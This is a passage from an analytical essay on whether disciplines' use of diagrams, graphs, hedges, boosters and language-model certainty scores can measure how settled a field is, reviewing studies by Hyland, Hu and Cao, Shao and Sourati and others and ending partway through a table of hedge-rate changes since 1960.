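Johansen and Pallavicini attribute the fall partly to what they call the formalist ideology, the view that proofs should rest on explicit rules and never on how a figure looks. Moritz Pasch argued in 1882 that a theorem is truly proved only if the proof is independent of the figure. David Hilbert warned students about relying on figures by showing them a well-known false proof that every triangle has two equal sides. The proof seems to work because a slightly wrong drawing puts a point inside the triangle when it actually lies outside. The picture was persuasive, compact and easy to copy, but it led to a false conclusion. Mathematicians made their agreement more secure by trusting such pictures less.

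The diagrams that came back in the 1950s were mostly of a new kind, the commutative diagram, in which arrows connect mathematical objects and different routes between the same two points give the same result. Of the 88 diagrams in the 1955 papers, 70 were of this type or close to it. Commutative diagrams follow strict rules, so mathematicians could use them without giving up formal standards. They were also the working notation of category theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the 1940s, and part of the rise may just reflect that branch's growth.

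Better typesetting probably also helped, but it can't explain the sudden drop around 1910. TeX, the typesetting program most mathematicians now use, arrived only around 1980, when the recovery was well under way.

The use of diagrams in mathematics changed because the field's standards of proof and research topics changed. This doesn't mean that mathematics was softer in 1935 than in 1905, or that it has been getting harder since. If such changes can make the share of papers with diagrams fall from 27 per cent to 4 and then rise to 65, an equally large difference between two fields at one date need not reflect a difference in consensus either.

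Mathematics is an exception that Latour's thesis can't explain, unless equations count as inscriptions. A defender of Latour can say that they do, and that mathematicians therefore never stopped using inscriptions. Hilbert said something similar in 1900, when he called arithmetical symbols "written diagrams". But if equations count, harder sciences should print more of them, and Arsenault and colleagues found no such pattern. Restricting the thesis to fields that collect data would remove the exception, but it isn't clear that Latour's reasons for the thesis apply only to those fields.

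### Tables as a habit

Some fields print few graphs even though graphs would suit their results. In 2007 the political scientists Jonathan Kastellec and Eduardo Leoni redrew tables from their discipline's journals as graphs. A typical political science table lists the estimated effects of a dozen factors on, say, how people vote, with a margin of error beside each number. A graph can show the same information with a dot for each factor and a line through it for the margin of error, so readers can see at a glance which effects are large and which might be zero.

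Wheeler's *A Comment on Data visualization in Sociology* quotes a review by Kieran Healy and James Moody, who observe that sociologists, too, almost always present sophisticated statistical models in dense tables. They add that such tables may signal rigour even when most readers can't decipher them. If so, researchers in a soft field who want to look scientific might add tables, which would make the field look even softer when measured by graph area.

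Wheeler asks whether custom or technology kept sociologists from using graphs, and proposes measuring how much page space they gave to graphs over time. If drawing graphs by hand was the obstacle, that share should have risen once software could draw them. Ignorance of graphs seems an unlikely explanation, since social scientists had good examples to copy. Wheeler mentions Shaw and McKay's maps of juvenile delinquency and a 1926 paper by the statistician Yule that used 22 graphs. Yet criminology, which has a long tradition of mapping crime, had the lowest share of both graphs and other illustrations in the 2021 survey.

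Tables took up about 6.5 per cent of the page area in those criminology articles. Converting half of that space to graphs of the same size would have raised the discipline's graph area from 1.6 to 4.9 per cent, close to the average for the whole survey. A change of format could therefore triple the discipline's score without any new findings or any change of opinion about old ones. Half may be optimistic, since some of the tables were probably lists that no one could plot.

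### Longer articles

Soft fields also publish longer articles, which reduces their fractional graph area. Macmillan's *Differences across Disciplines* gives citation counts from Hyland's collection of articles, both per paper and per thousand words, and dividing the first by the second gives the average article length. Articles averaged about 8,140 words in the four soft disciplines and about 4,390 in the four hard ones, a ratio of 1.86. With the same graphs, the longer articles would have about 46 per cent less fractional graph area (1 − 1/1.86).

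In the 2021 survey, biology had about 5.2 times the graph area of criminology. If article lengths in the two fields differ by the same ratio as in Hyland's articles, correcting for length would reduce this to about 2.8 times. The correction assumes that the extra pages in longer articles contain no graphs, which is plausible if those pages hold a longer literature review but less plausible if they report a second experiment.

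Whether diagram use in mathematics rose or fell between 1905 and 2005 depends on the measure. The share of papers with a diagram rose from 27 to 49 per cent, but the average paper grew from 14 pages to 43, and the number of diagrams per page fell slightly, from 0.11 to 0.09. Johansen and Pallavicini found a correlation of 0.50 between the average length of papers in a given year and the share that had diagrams. They call this weak, though it would account for a quarter of the variation in that share between years.

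If Kuhn was right that shared foundations let authors write less, then consensus affects graph area partly through paper length, and correcting comparisons for length would remove part of what the measure is meant to detect. Without the correction, part of the score reflects how much authors write rather than how much they use graphs, and a researcher could measure that part by counting pages.

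## Counting hedges and boosters by discipline

Linguists who count hedges divide by the amount of text to correct for article length, as people who measure graphs do. They usually also count boosters, which are words and phrases such as "clearly" or "prove" that express certainty in a claim. If hard fields are more settled, we might expect their authors to hedge less and boost more. The published counts mostly show less hedging in hard fields, but not more boosting.

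### How the counting works

Hyland asked people in eight disciplines to name leading journals in their fields, then picked 30 articles per discipline at random from current issues. That gave 240 articles and about 1.3 million words. A program searched them for 320 words and phrases that might express the writer's attitude or address the reader, including hedges and boosters. Hyland examined every hit in context and threw out the false ones, and a colleague independently checked a sample. The result for each discipline is a rate:

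hedges per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (hits left after reading) / (total words)

A 6,000-word article with 90 hedges has a rate of 15 hedges per thousand words. Dividing by length matters because articles in soft fields are longer. Hyland's figures imply about 127 hedges in the average soft-field article and 40 in the average hard-field one, a ratio of about three. Per thousand words, the ratio is only 1.7.

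Reading each word in context matters because most of the words on the list have other uses. "Could" is a hedge when it expresses a possibility, as in "the signal could be noise", but not when it reports an ability, as in "the old sensor could detect a single photon". "Suggest" is a hedge when it presents an inference, as in "the fossils suggest a warmer climate", but not when it means propose, as in "two referees suggested a new title".

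Hu and Cao (2015), in *Disciplinary and Paradigmatic Influences on Interactional Metadiscourse in Research Articles*, marked everything by hand instead of searching automatically, because whether a word is a hedge or a booster depends on its context. They point out that "show" is a booster when a study shows that an assumption is wrong, but not when a figure shows how many participants dropped out. "Should" is a hedge when it expresses an expectation, but not when it tells people what to do. Two coders marked the same nine articles, and their agreement was 0.97 for hedges but 0.71 for boosters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so booster counts are probably less reliable than hedge counts.

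False hits do the most harm when one field has more of them than another. Mathematicians often begin a proof with "Assume that *x* is positive", which sets a condition and expresses no uncertainty. A program that counts every "assume" as a hedge will make mathematicians look unusually cautious.

### Rates in eight disciplines

These are Hyland's rates per 1,000 words, with the number of hedges for each booster in the last column:

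| Discipline | Hedges | Boosters | Hedges per booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| *Average of the soft fields* | 17.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
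| *Average of the hard fields* | 10.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Authors in the soft fields hedged about once every 56 words, and those in the hard fields about once every 98. Every soft field had a higher rate than every hard one. If hedging were unrelated to the grouping, that would happen by chance once in 70 times. In the table, the soft fields had 1.7 times as many hedges and 1.6 times as many boosters as the hard fields, although Hyland writes that they had about two and a half times as many of both.

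Hedging is a poor guide to hardness within each group. Mechanical engineers hedged less than physicists, and marketing researchers hedged more than philosophers. Biology's hedge rate is much closer to that of sociology than to that of physics. Hyland's table gives only averages, but in Hu and Cao's articles the hedge rate had a standard deviation of about 4.5. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of 30 articles would have a standard error of about 1.2. The gap of 1.1 between sociology and biology could easily be due to chance, while the gap of 4.0 between biology and physics probably isn't.

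Biologists may hedge more because they often have several possible causes for one observation. In one of Hyland's examples, the authors offer three possible reasons for something they saw when the water in a plant froze and thawed, and hedge all three. A sociologist explaining a change in crime rates has a similar range of possible causes. The low rate for physics may not hold for the whole discipline, since Hyland lists the physics articles as "magnetic physics".

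A field's hardness explains booster rates even less well than hedge rates. Philosophers used the most boosters, though hardly anyone thinks philosophy is the most settled of the eight fields. Physicists used more boosters than sociologists, which might reflect the confidence of a settled field. On average, writers in soft fields used more hedges and more boosters. Across the eight disciplines, hedge and booster rates had a correlation of about 0.66, though with so few data points the true value could be close to zero.

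Philosophers use more hedges and more boosters than physicists. Both counts probably measure, in part, how often authors comment on certainty at all. If hedges simply measured doubt and boosters measured confidence, philosophers would be both less certain and more certain than physicists. A physicist who writes "the resistance falls to zero below 4 kelvin" uses neither marker, but that doesn't show a lack of confidence.

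Authors in some fields comment on certainty more often than authors in others, and dividing hedges by boosters should correct for this. If authors in hard fields are more confident, they should use fewer hedges per booster. On average they do, but the difference is small, with 2.3 hedges per booster in hard fields and 2.5 in soft fields. The two highest ratios also belong to hard fields, biology and electronic engineering. The ratio therefore separates hard from soft fields less well than hedges alone.

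### What authors use hedges for

Authors hedge for at least three reasons: for accuracy, for their own sake and for the reader's sake. In *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles*, Takimoto (2015) takes this distinction from Hyland's earlier work.

A hedge can make a claim more accurate by making it only as strong as the evidence allows. In Takimoto's collection of 56 articles, "approximately" appeared 72 times in the natural sciences and 7 times in the humanities and social sciences, although less than half of the words came from the natural sciences. Someone who reports that one energy is approximately five times another isn't unsure of the finding, and may have measured it very carefully. Researchers seem to use this kind of hedge because they have numbers to report, which if anything is more typical of hard fields.

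Other hedges protect the author. Hu and Cao note that writers often make "the results" the subject of "suggest", so that the claim seems to come from the data. Authors may also list a study's possible limitations before a critic can. Hedges can also be a matter of politeness. Telling colleagues what to research next is a bit presumptuous, so authors write that future studies "could" look into a topic.

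A count of hedges combines those that match a claim to its evidence, those that are polite, and those that protect the author. The first kind may tell us something about how settled a field is, but the other two depend more on manners and on what referees punish. Separating them would be difficult because a single "may" can serve all three purposes, and the author might not know which mattered most.

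### Why soft fields might use more of both

Hyland's explanation is that research in the natural sciences often needs expensive equipment and years of training, so a small number of groups work on the same problems for a long time. Their readers already know the earlier papers and can tell whether an author applied the usual procedures properly. So an author can report a result without much commentary, and readers will see why it matters.

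Authors in soft fields have less control over the variables they study than authors in hard fields, their results are more diverse, and their readers share fewer grounds for accepting a claim. So they hedge, which acknowledges that a reader may prefer another interpretation. But they also need readers to take them seriously, which Hyland thinks is why they boost.

Hyland's interviews suggest that a booster can be a sign that the author expects resistance, or even has doubts, rather than that the matter is settled. One sociologist said that "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say", and described this as building a façade of authority. A philosopher said that authors have to seem to believe their own arguments to be credible.

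The scientists described different pressures. A physicist admitted making decisions about the findings but thought it more convincing to tie those decisions closely to the results. A biologist said colleagues discourage people from nailing "their colours to the mast", partly because those who do might not get published. That gives biologists a reason to hedge and avoid boosters whatever the evidence. These are only a few people's accounts of their own motives, but they make it harder to treat hedges and boosters as direct evidence of what writers believe.

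Takimoto's counts show the same difference in how authors present themselves. "Think" appeared 128 times in the humanities articles and 5 times in the natural science articles, while "indicate" appeared 14 and 122 times, respectively. "I think the two are related" and "the data indicate that the two are related" may express equal confidence, and the choice between them seems to be mostly genre convention.

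If Hyland is right about shared background, the hedge rate has some connection to consensus, because readers who agree on methods need less persuading. But the rate should then change when the same research is presented to a different audience. Hyland and Zou's study of three-minute talks by doctoral students seems to fit this. According to Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, students in the hard sciences used more markers of attitude than students in the social sciences, and most of these markers were hedges and boosters. Hyland's theory can explain this, since such talks are meant for a wide audience that doesn't share the speaker's background. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a field's hardness from its hedges, because a field doesn't become softer when its students address a wider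 audience.

The theory can also be made to fit almost any result after the fact. If soft fields had turned out to have fewer boosters, someone could have said that their authors were too cautious to use them. The theory doesn't obviously predict that biologists hedge much more than physicists, or that marketing researchers hedge more than sociologists. Testing it properly would require measuring how much background readers share in each field and checking whether authors hedge more where readers share less.

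### Other articles and other word lists

Takimoto repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, with seven articles from each of eight disciplines. Linguistics, philosophy, marketing and sociology averaged 28.9 hedges per 1,000 words. Physics, chemistry and two kinds of engineering averaged 17.3. The ratio is 1.7, the same as in Hyland's table, and the softer fields again had more boosters. All the authors were native speakers of English, so language background can't explain the gap.

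The rates are much higher than Hyland's, probably because Takimoto also counted nouns such as "theory" as hedges and "truth" and "evidence" as boosters. "Truth" was the second most common booster, with 291 occurrences, and many of them probably came from philosophers writing about truth. But even if all of them came from philosophy and none was really a booster, philosophy's rate would only fall from 28.8 boosters per 1,000 words to about 22.5, still nearly twice that of any other field.

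The hedge-to-booster ratio depends more on which articles a study samples and which words it counts than on the discipline. Electronic engineering has one of the highest ratios in Hyland's table, at 3.0, but Takimoto's electrical engineering articles have one of the lowest in that study, at 1.5. The ratio for physics is 1.6 in Hyland's table and 2.2 in Takimoto's.

Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra used a larger collection of about 1.6 million words, from articles published between 2016 and 2020. Their hard fields were chemistry, engineering, mathematics and physics, and their soft fields were business, history, linguistics and political science. Their appendix gives 8.4 hedges per 1,000 words in the hard fields and 9.5 in the soft ones, although they write in one passage that hedges were more frequent in the hard sciences. The gap between the two groups is small, and history had a rate of only 7.1,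 well below the 9.8 in physics.

The same lead author published a second count in Russian, *Хеджирование в точных и гуманитарных дисциплинах* (Смирнова, 2026), using a different list of 81 hedges. It also covers eight disciplines, the same five years and 1.6 million words. It almost certainly uses the same articles, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it does show how much the results depend on which hedges are counted. The rates for six kinds of hedge add up to 10.7 per 1,000 words in the hard fields and 14.3 in the soft ones, a noticeably wider gap than in the first count.

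| Study | Hedges per 1,000 words, hard fields | Hedges per 1,000 words, soft fields | Soft ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland | 10.3 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| Takimoto | 17.3 | 28.9 | 1.7 |
| Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra | 8.4 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| Смирнова | 10.7 | 14.3 | 1.3 |

All four ratios are above 1, which gives some support to the basic pattern. The smaller ratios may partly reflect the choice of disciplines, or changes in writing habits since Hyland's articles appeared. They may also reflect the word "can", which both newer lists count as a hedge. Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra found that "can", "could", "may" and "might" together were about equally common in hard and soft fields, at 5.4 and 5.6 per 1,000 words. Since "can" usually reports an ability, including it adds many hits to every field and makes the fields look more alike. Adverbs such as "perhaps" and "often" separated the two groups much better,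 and were more than twice as common in the soft fields in the 2026 count.

That count also includes several false hits, because Смирнова checked only some of the results by hand. Physicists had the highest rate of hedging adjectives, largely because they write phrases such as "all possible values", where "possible" expresses no doubt. Mathematicians had a high rate of hedging verbs because of "assume".

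A clustering program grouped the eight disciplines by their rates for three kinds of hedge, and put mathematics with the soft fields and political science with the hard ones. Political science had the highest total hedge rate, but the program misplaced it because authors in that field rarely used noun phrases such as "kind of" and "certain extent", which appeared about 12 times in 200,000 words. A few more of these phrases might have moved the discipline to the other group.

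Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra sorted all eight disciplines correctly using other features of grammar. Their statistical model kept attitude words such as "important", adverbs such as "probably", and clauses that follow certain adjectives, nouns and verbs. Given one article from a hard field and one from a soft field, it would rank them correctly about 93 per cent of the time. The separate counts of hedges and boosters added too little to stay in the model. Cautious wording is still relevant, because adverbs such as "perhaps" are also hedges. But a program can evidently identify a discipline's style without measuring how confident its writers are, so success at sorting disciplines is weak evidence that hedges measure certainty. Language models that score whole sentences for confidence are an attempt to measure certainty more directly.

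### Research methods within social science

Hu and Cao's results are probably the most serious problem for using hedges to measure hardness. They compared 120 articles from parts of applied linguistics, education and psychology. Half the articles in each field were quantitative and half were qualitative. They analyzed only the text after the methods section, where authors present and interpret their findings.

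The three fields hardly differed in hedging, with averages of 9.3, 8.6 and 9.1 hedges per 1,000 words. Quantitative articles hedged far more than qualitative ones, with 11.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 6.5. Research method accounted for about a third of the variation among articles, and field for less than 1 per cent.

The hedge rate in statistical research is 1.8 times the rate in interview research, about the same ratio as between soft and hard fields in Hyland's table. Most people would consider statistical research harder than interviews, so the difference looks like it runs in the wrong direction. If a social science replaced half of its interviews with surveys and experiments, its hedge rate would probably rise, and on a simple reading the field would seem to have become softer.

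Hu and Cao's explanation is that quantitative researchers usually have to infer causes from probabilities. A correlation between class size and test scores has many possible explanations, so a careful author hedges. Qualitative researchers can often report the reasons participants gave for their actions, which may make them more confident in their interpretations. That seems plausible, though more confidence would not make them more likely to be right.

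The difference may also come from how many claims articles make per page. The qualitative sections averaged about 5,600 words and the quantitative ones about 3,600. Multiplying average rates by average lengths gives roughly 37 hedges in a qualitative article and 42 in a quantitative one. Perhaps both kinds of author hedge a similar number of claims, but qualitative authors include more description of people and events. This could also explain the low rate in history, where authors spend many pages recounting what happened.

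Quantitative articles also had more boosters than qualitative ones, 3.3 per 1,000 words against 1.9. Their authors have many statistical results to report, and they often write that a test "showed" something. Both kinds of article had about 3.5 hedges per booster. Here the ratio does cancel out the general habit of commenting on claims, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of research.

The use of boosters did vary by field, with applied linguists and education researchers using about twice as many as psychologists. Hu and Cao suggest that psychologists depend more on accepted procedures and less on the author's personal authority, an explanation that resembles Hyland's account of the natural sciences.

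Hedge rates in the 60 quantitative articles ranged from 1.8 to 23.7 per 1,000 words, a far bigger difference than the one between philosophy and mechanical engineering. As with graphs, one article is a poor guide to its field. Even field averages could mislead if one field does mostly experiments and the other mostly interviews, unless the researchers compare articles that use similar methods.

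## Scoring certainty with language models

Authors often express doubt without using words found on lists of hedges. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) gives the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". None of these words is on the paper's list of hedges, but the author plainly doesn't know whether one thing causes the other. A language model trained on people's ratings of how confident sentences sound can give such a sentence a low certainty score.

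### From people's ratings to a score

Pei and Jurgens collected about 2,200 findings, half from research abstracts and half from news reports. Trained readers rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 out of 1, so even trained readers differ somewhat in their ratings.

They then trained SciBERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of scientific English from a large collection of articles. SciBERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, which depend on the order and context of the words as well as on the words themselves. A final step combines these numbers into one score:

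certainty score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and the rest of the model until the scores come close to the readers' ratings. Nobody has to decide in advance which words express doubt. However, it is harder to find out why a sentence got its score than to check a count of "may" and "perhaps".

On a random sample of findings, SciBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings. A simpler model that used only the frequency of each listed hedge had a correlation of −0.02, no better than guessing. Pei and Jurgens attribute this mainly to how few findings contain a hedge, since hedge frequencies can't be used to distinguish findings that have none. Hedge counts did better on the full set of labelled findings, for which the researchers had deliberately picked many hedged sentences. Their correlation with the ratings in that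 set had a strength of 0.55. The counts may also work better for whole articles, which contain dozens of hedges, than for single sentences.

A correlation of 0.57 means that the scores account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Random errors of that size hardly matter in an average over a million papers. But if the scores are too low for one field's style of writing and too high for another's, averaging over more papers won't remove that error.

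### Ten fields compared

Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, applied this model to about 24 million abstracts from ten fields. A program first picked out the sentences in each abstract that stated a conclusion. To choose a scoring method, they labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand, 237 as uncertain, 662 as neutral and 50 as certain, and compared five methods with these labels:

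- the SciBERT model that Pei and Jurgens had trained
- an older type of neural network, trained on biomedical sentences, from Prieto, Deus and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven classification of the certainty of scholarly assertions*
- a general language model with no training on certainty, which judged whether each sentence fitted "It is certain" or "It is uncertain"
- GPT-4, which rated each sentence from 1 to 100
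- a count of hedges from a list of 540

The two models trained on certainty ratings matched the labels clearly better than the other three methods, with SciBERT slightly ahead. The list of hedges did worse than these models even though its hedges came from biomedical articles and general texts, which should have made it well suited to the test. GPT-4's result dates from September 2023, so it is little evidence about current models.

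Many abstracts have more than one conclusion sentence. Shao and Sourati gave each paper the score of its least certain one:

*c*(paper) = min{*c*(*s*₁), *c*(*s*₂), …, *c*(*s*ₖ)}

Each abstract gets the score of its least certain conclusion, so an abstract with three conclusions that score 2.6, 2.4 and 1.3 gets 1.3. The researchers had tried averaging, but most sentences were neutral, so the averages differed little between abstracts. They also argue that a single uncertain sentence is enough to show that an abstract's authors lack confidence in part of their findings.

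Physics, mathematics, computer science, electrical engineering, materials science and chemistry generally sounded more certain than psychology, economics and sociology. Biology sounded the least certain. Biologists also hedged more than authors in the other hard fields in Hyland's table, though less than sociologists.

A word search across 24 subject areas gave a broadly similar order. Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, found uncertainty words in 32 per cent of journal items in psychology, 26 per cent in the social sciences, 25 in economics, 7 in mathematics, 6 in physics and 4 in chemistry. Biochemistry was in the middle at 15 per cent, so the two methods rank biology differently.

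The order could come from the kind of claim authors make in each field. An engineer can end an abstract with a measurement, such as a new circuit using 20 per cent less power, while a biologist more often ends with an inference about why cells behaved as they did. If biologists reported only their measurements, their scores would probably rise, though they would know no more about cells. Economics shows that mathematical methods alone don't make authors sound certain.

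### When physics began to sound less certain

Certainty scores in physics rose from 1910 until the late 1930s and then fell sharply. Electrical engineering, materials science and most other technical fields followed, but mathematics did not. The decline lasted until sometime between 1955 and 1960.

Topics related to quantum mechanics contributed most to the fall. Shao and Sourati suggest a link to the First World War's effect on German physicists, some of whom developed quantum theory in the hostile intellectual climate that followed. The dates fit poorly, because physicists worked out the core of quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, when the scores were still rising.

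The model may also give some technical language too low a certainty score. Quantum physicists write about probabilities and uncertainties that their theory predicts exactly, and a model trained on news reports and abstracts might score those words as signs of doubt. That wouldn't explain why scores recovered after 1960, when physicists were still writing about quantum mechanics. The mix of old papers that have an English abstract in the database may also have changed. It seems unwise to conclude from this curve that physicists became less sure of their results.

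### The same field in different places

In every group of fields, papers from western Europe, North America and Oceania had the lowest average certainty, and papers from eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest. Shao and Sourati assigned a paper to a country only if its first and last authors both worked there. In physics, papers from China scored about as low as Western ones. The gap between developed and developing countries was smaller in computer science and electrical engineering.

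Physicists in Russia and Canada use the same equations and cite many of the same results. If their abstracts still sound different, part of the score must reflect how they learned to write, or perhaps which topics and journals they choose. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) cites studies in which native English speakers hedged more than authors with another first language. But most western Europeans aren't native speakers either, so language background can't be the whole explanation. A field's average certainty score will also depend on where its authors work, so it could fall just because more of its papers come from California.

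Pei and Jurgens also found that findings sounded more certain when a paper had more authors or appeared in a journal with a lower impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. They suggest that stricter reviewing at high-impact journals may make authors describe their certainty more precisely, in which case a low certainty score could be a sign of careful work.

### Closed groups of co-authors

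In most science and engineering fields, authors in more closed specialties sounded more certain. Shao and Sourati measured how closed a specialty was from its co-authorships over the previous ten years:

closedness = authors in the specialty / (authors in the specialty + their outside co-authors)

A specialty of five authors who have written with two outsiders scores 5/7, or about 0.71. The main text instead describes the measure as the share of links to outsiders, but the formula in the appendix fits the paper's interpretation of the result. Electrical engineering was the main exception.

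The link was statistically significant in most of those fields, but it could still be weak. In a year with 10,000 papers, a correlation of only 0.02 is significant at the usual level.

Shao and Sourati call this an echo-chamber effect, in which people become more certain because they rarely meet other views. A kinder explanation, based on Hyland's theory of shared background, is that authors who write for close colleagues don't need to qualify every claim. Under either explanation, a small, isolated group could get a high certainty score for work that most of the discipline rejects. The score would then reflect agreement within the group, which isn't the kind of consensus people usually have in mind when they call a field hard.

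### Weak points in the method

The winning model learned from Pei and Jurgens's ratings, but it was chosen using the 949 labelled sentences, which all came from the life sciences. The best method for sentences about proteins may not be the best for sentences about theorems. Only 50 of the 949 sentences were labelled certain, so the test mostly showed whether a method could tell doubtful sentences from neutral ones, and much less whether it could tell neutral ones from confident ones.

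Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, trained programs to find uncertainty words in one kind of text and tested them on another. When both the field and the type of text changed substantially, accuracy generally fell by 6 to 10 points on a 100-point measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When only one changed, and only moderately, accuracy fell little or not at all. Shao and Sourati stayed with abstracts, which helps, but moving from cell biology to mathematics is a large change of field. Szarvas and colleagues note that "probable" in a mathematics paper usually has its technical meaning.

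Taking the lowest sentence score makes papers with more conclusion sentences look less certain, even if their wording is no more cautious. About a quarter of the 949 labelled sentences were uncertain. If each conclusion sentence independently had that chance of being uncertain, 25 per cent of abstracts with one conclusion sentence would get a low score, compared with 68 per cent of those with four (1 − 0.75⁴).

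This could affect biology in particular. Shao and Sourati found at least one conclusion sentence in 55 per cent of English abstracts in biology, compared with 31 per cent in physics and 20 per cent in psychology. Biology abstracts therefore probably contain more such sentences on average, which would lower their scores. Psychology's low score can't have the same cause. Comparing only abstracts with exactly one conclusion sentence would show whether biology still scores lowest.

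### Whose doubt, and about what

A single score for a sentence doesn't show what the author is unsure of. Pei and Jurgens therefore also had their readers label six aspects of each finding, any of which an author can present as certain or uncertain:

| Aspect | What it concerns | Example of uncertain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A specific quantity | "roughly 40 patients" |
| Extent | How large a share or change is | "a moderate rise in rainfall" |
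| Probability | Whether something is so | "the gene possibly affects growth" |
| Framing | How the authors present the finding | "we suspect that" |
| Condition | What the finding depends on | "if the samples were typical" |
| Suggestion | What people should do | "doctors should perhaps test earlier" |

Uncertainty about probability or suggestions lowered the readers' overall ratings sharply, while uncertainty about number or extent lowered them only a little. So the "approximately" in a careful measurement should affect the trained score less than it affects a hedge count.

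The aspects can also help identify overclaiming. *RIGOURATE* (2026) reports that overstated claims in papers express more certainty about probability, extent and number, with words such as "guaranteed" and "completely". They contain slightly fewer words such as "show" and "demonstrate", which many lists count as boosters. A high certainty score alone therefore can't distinguish strong evidence from exaggeration.

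Word counts also don't show whose uncertainty a sentence expresses. Suppose an author writes that earlier studies disagree about whether sleep improves memory, and then reports a clear result. The doubt concerns the earlier studies, but it still raises the article's hedge count. Fields with long literature reviews could look less certain for that reason alone.

*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes UnScientify, a system that makes this distinction. It searches for 89 patterns in twelve groups, including predictions, conditions and statements of disagreement. It then discards sentences in which other words cancel the doubt, as when authors write that their results confirm a hypothesis. Finally, it uses citations and phrases such as "our study" to decide whether the uncertainty belongs to the authors, to earlier researchers or to both.

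UnScientify's rules were right on 80.8 per cent of 975 hand-labelled sentences. The best trained model was right on 79.9 per cent, a difference of about nine sentences, and a version of SciBERT on only 67.6 per cent. This seems to contradict Shao and Sourati's result, but UnScientify is much more elaborate than a list of 540 hedges, and the task was only to detect whether a sentence was uncertain, not how uncertain it was. The comparison may also favour the rules. The researchers kept the test sentences out of the models' training, but they wrote the rules from labelled phrases, some of which may have come from those sentences.

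UnScientify also overestimates uncertainty. It caught 96 per cent of the uncertain sentences but wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the others. It would therefore label about 60 per cent of the sentences in this collection as uncertain, when the true figure was 45 per cent.

Chen and colleagues argue that doubt within a single claim differs from doubt caused by conflicting findings. They compared about 35,500 sentences on viruses that mentioned conflicting findings with a similar number that didn't. "Inconclusive" was 42 times as common in the first group, and "may" was nearly twice as common. But "could" was slightly less common, and "appear" was less than half as common, so hedges as a whole are an unreliable sign of conflict.

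They also point out that a field can be deeply uncertain even if none of its authors express any doubt, because rival schools may each be sure of their own beliefs. Even a model that scored certainty perfectly would miss this. If half of a field's papers confidently asserted a theory and the other half confidently rejected it, the model would give all of them high scores. Detecting the disagreement would require comparing what the papers claim.

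### Abstracts and full articles

*Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation* describes a labelled collection of biomedical abstracts in which about 92 per cent of the labelled statements carried no mark of uncertainty. The paper attributes the scarcity of doubt in abstracts to authors' wish to "sell" the most positive aspects of their work.

Thelwall tested whether abstracts leave out caution that appears later in the article. He used the language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the main result was stated in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of 14,149 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. The three ratings were similar in the two humanities and social science journals, but in the other six, which covered subjects such as chemistry, electronics and healthcare, the discussion was the most cautious section.

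If this holds more widely, abstracts exaggerate the difference in certainty between hard and soft fields, because chemists would sound more confident in their abstracts than in their discussions and sociologists would sound about the same in both. But some difference would probably remain in full articles. In 2026, Gutehrlé, Ningrum and Kauppinen applied UnScientify to the full texts of 31,849 articles in 16 disciplines and found that expressions of uncertainty tended to be more frequent in the social sciences and humanities.

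Thelwall's evidence is limited because the articles came from one publisher and no one compared the ratings with human judgments. Thelwall considered this comparison unnecessary because the study was about how language models interpret articles, but it matters for judging how cautious the authors were. The model also received each article whole, so it could identify the abstract and may have rated it partly on what abstracts are usually like.

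Thelwall also found the strongest claims in the formal sciences and the weakest in the humanities and social sciences, but warned that the model might use an article's topic as an indirect cue to its certainty. That would be circular, like asking people to rate fields whose reputations they already know. A model trained on text that describes physics as exact and sociology as inexact could give higher scores to sentences about electrons than to equally confident ones about voters. Researchers could test for this by swapping the topic words in otherwise identical sentences and checking whether the scores change.

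## How the markers change over time

Tracking each field over several decades helps show why physicists hedge less than sociologists, because physics in 1990 had much more in common with physics in 1960 than with sociology. Comparing the two fields in a single year can't show the reason. If hedging reflects agreement, a field's hedge rate should fall as its researchers come to agree. Historians and engineers reach agreement largely independently, so their hedge rates should mostly change at different times and by different amounts. A convention can spread through many fields at once, so if hedge rates fall together, convention is the more likely cause. Separate changes would be weaker evidence for agreement as the cause, because a convention can also change in one field alone.

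### Sixty years in four disciplines

Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted hedges and boosters in 240 articles from education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. For each discipline they took four articles from each of five leading journals in 1960, 1990 and 2020. They searched for more than 200 words and phrases and read every hit in context. Hedge rates fell by similar proportions in all four disciplines:

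| Discipline | 1960 to 1990 | 1990 to 2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −13% | −30% | −39% |
| History | −14% | −26% | −37% |
| Mechanical engineering | −33% | −8% | −38% |
| Physics | −34% | −10% | −40% |

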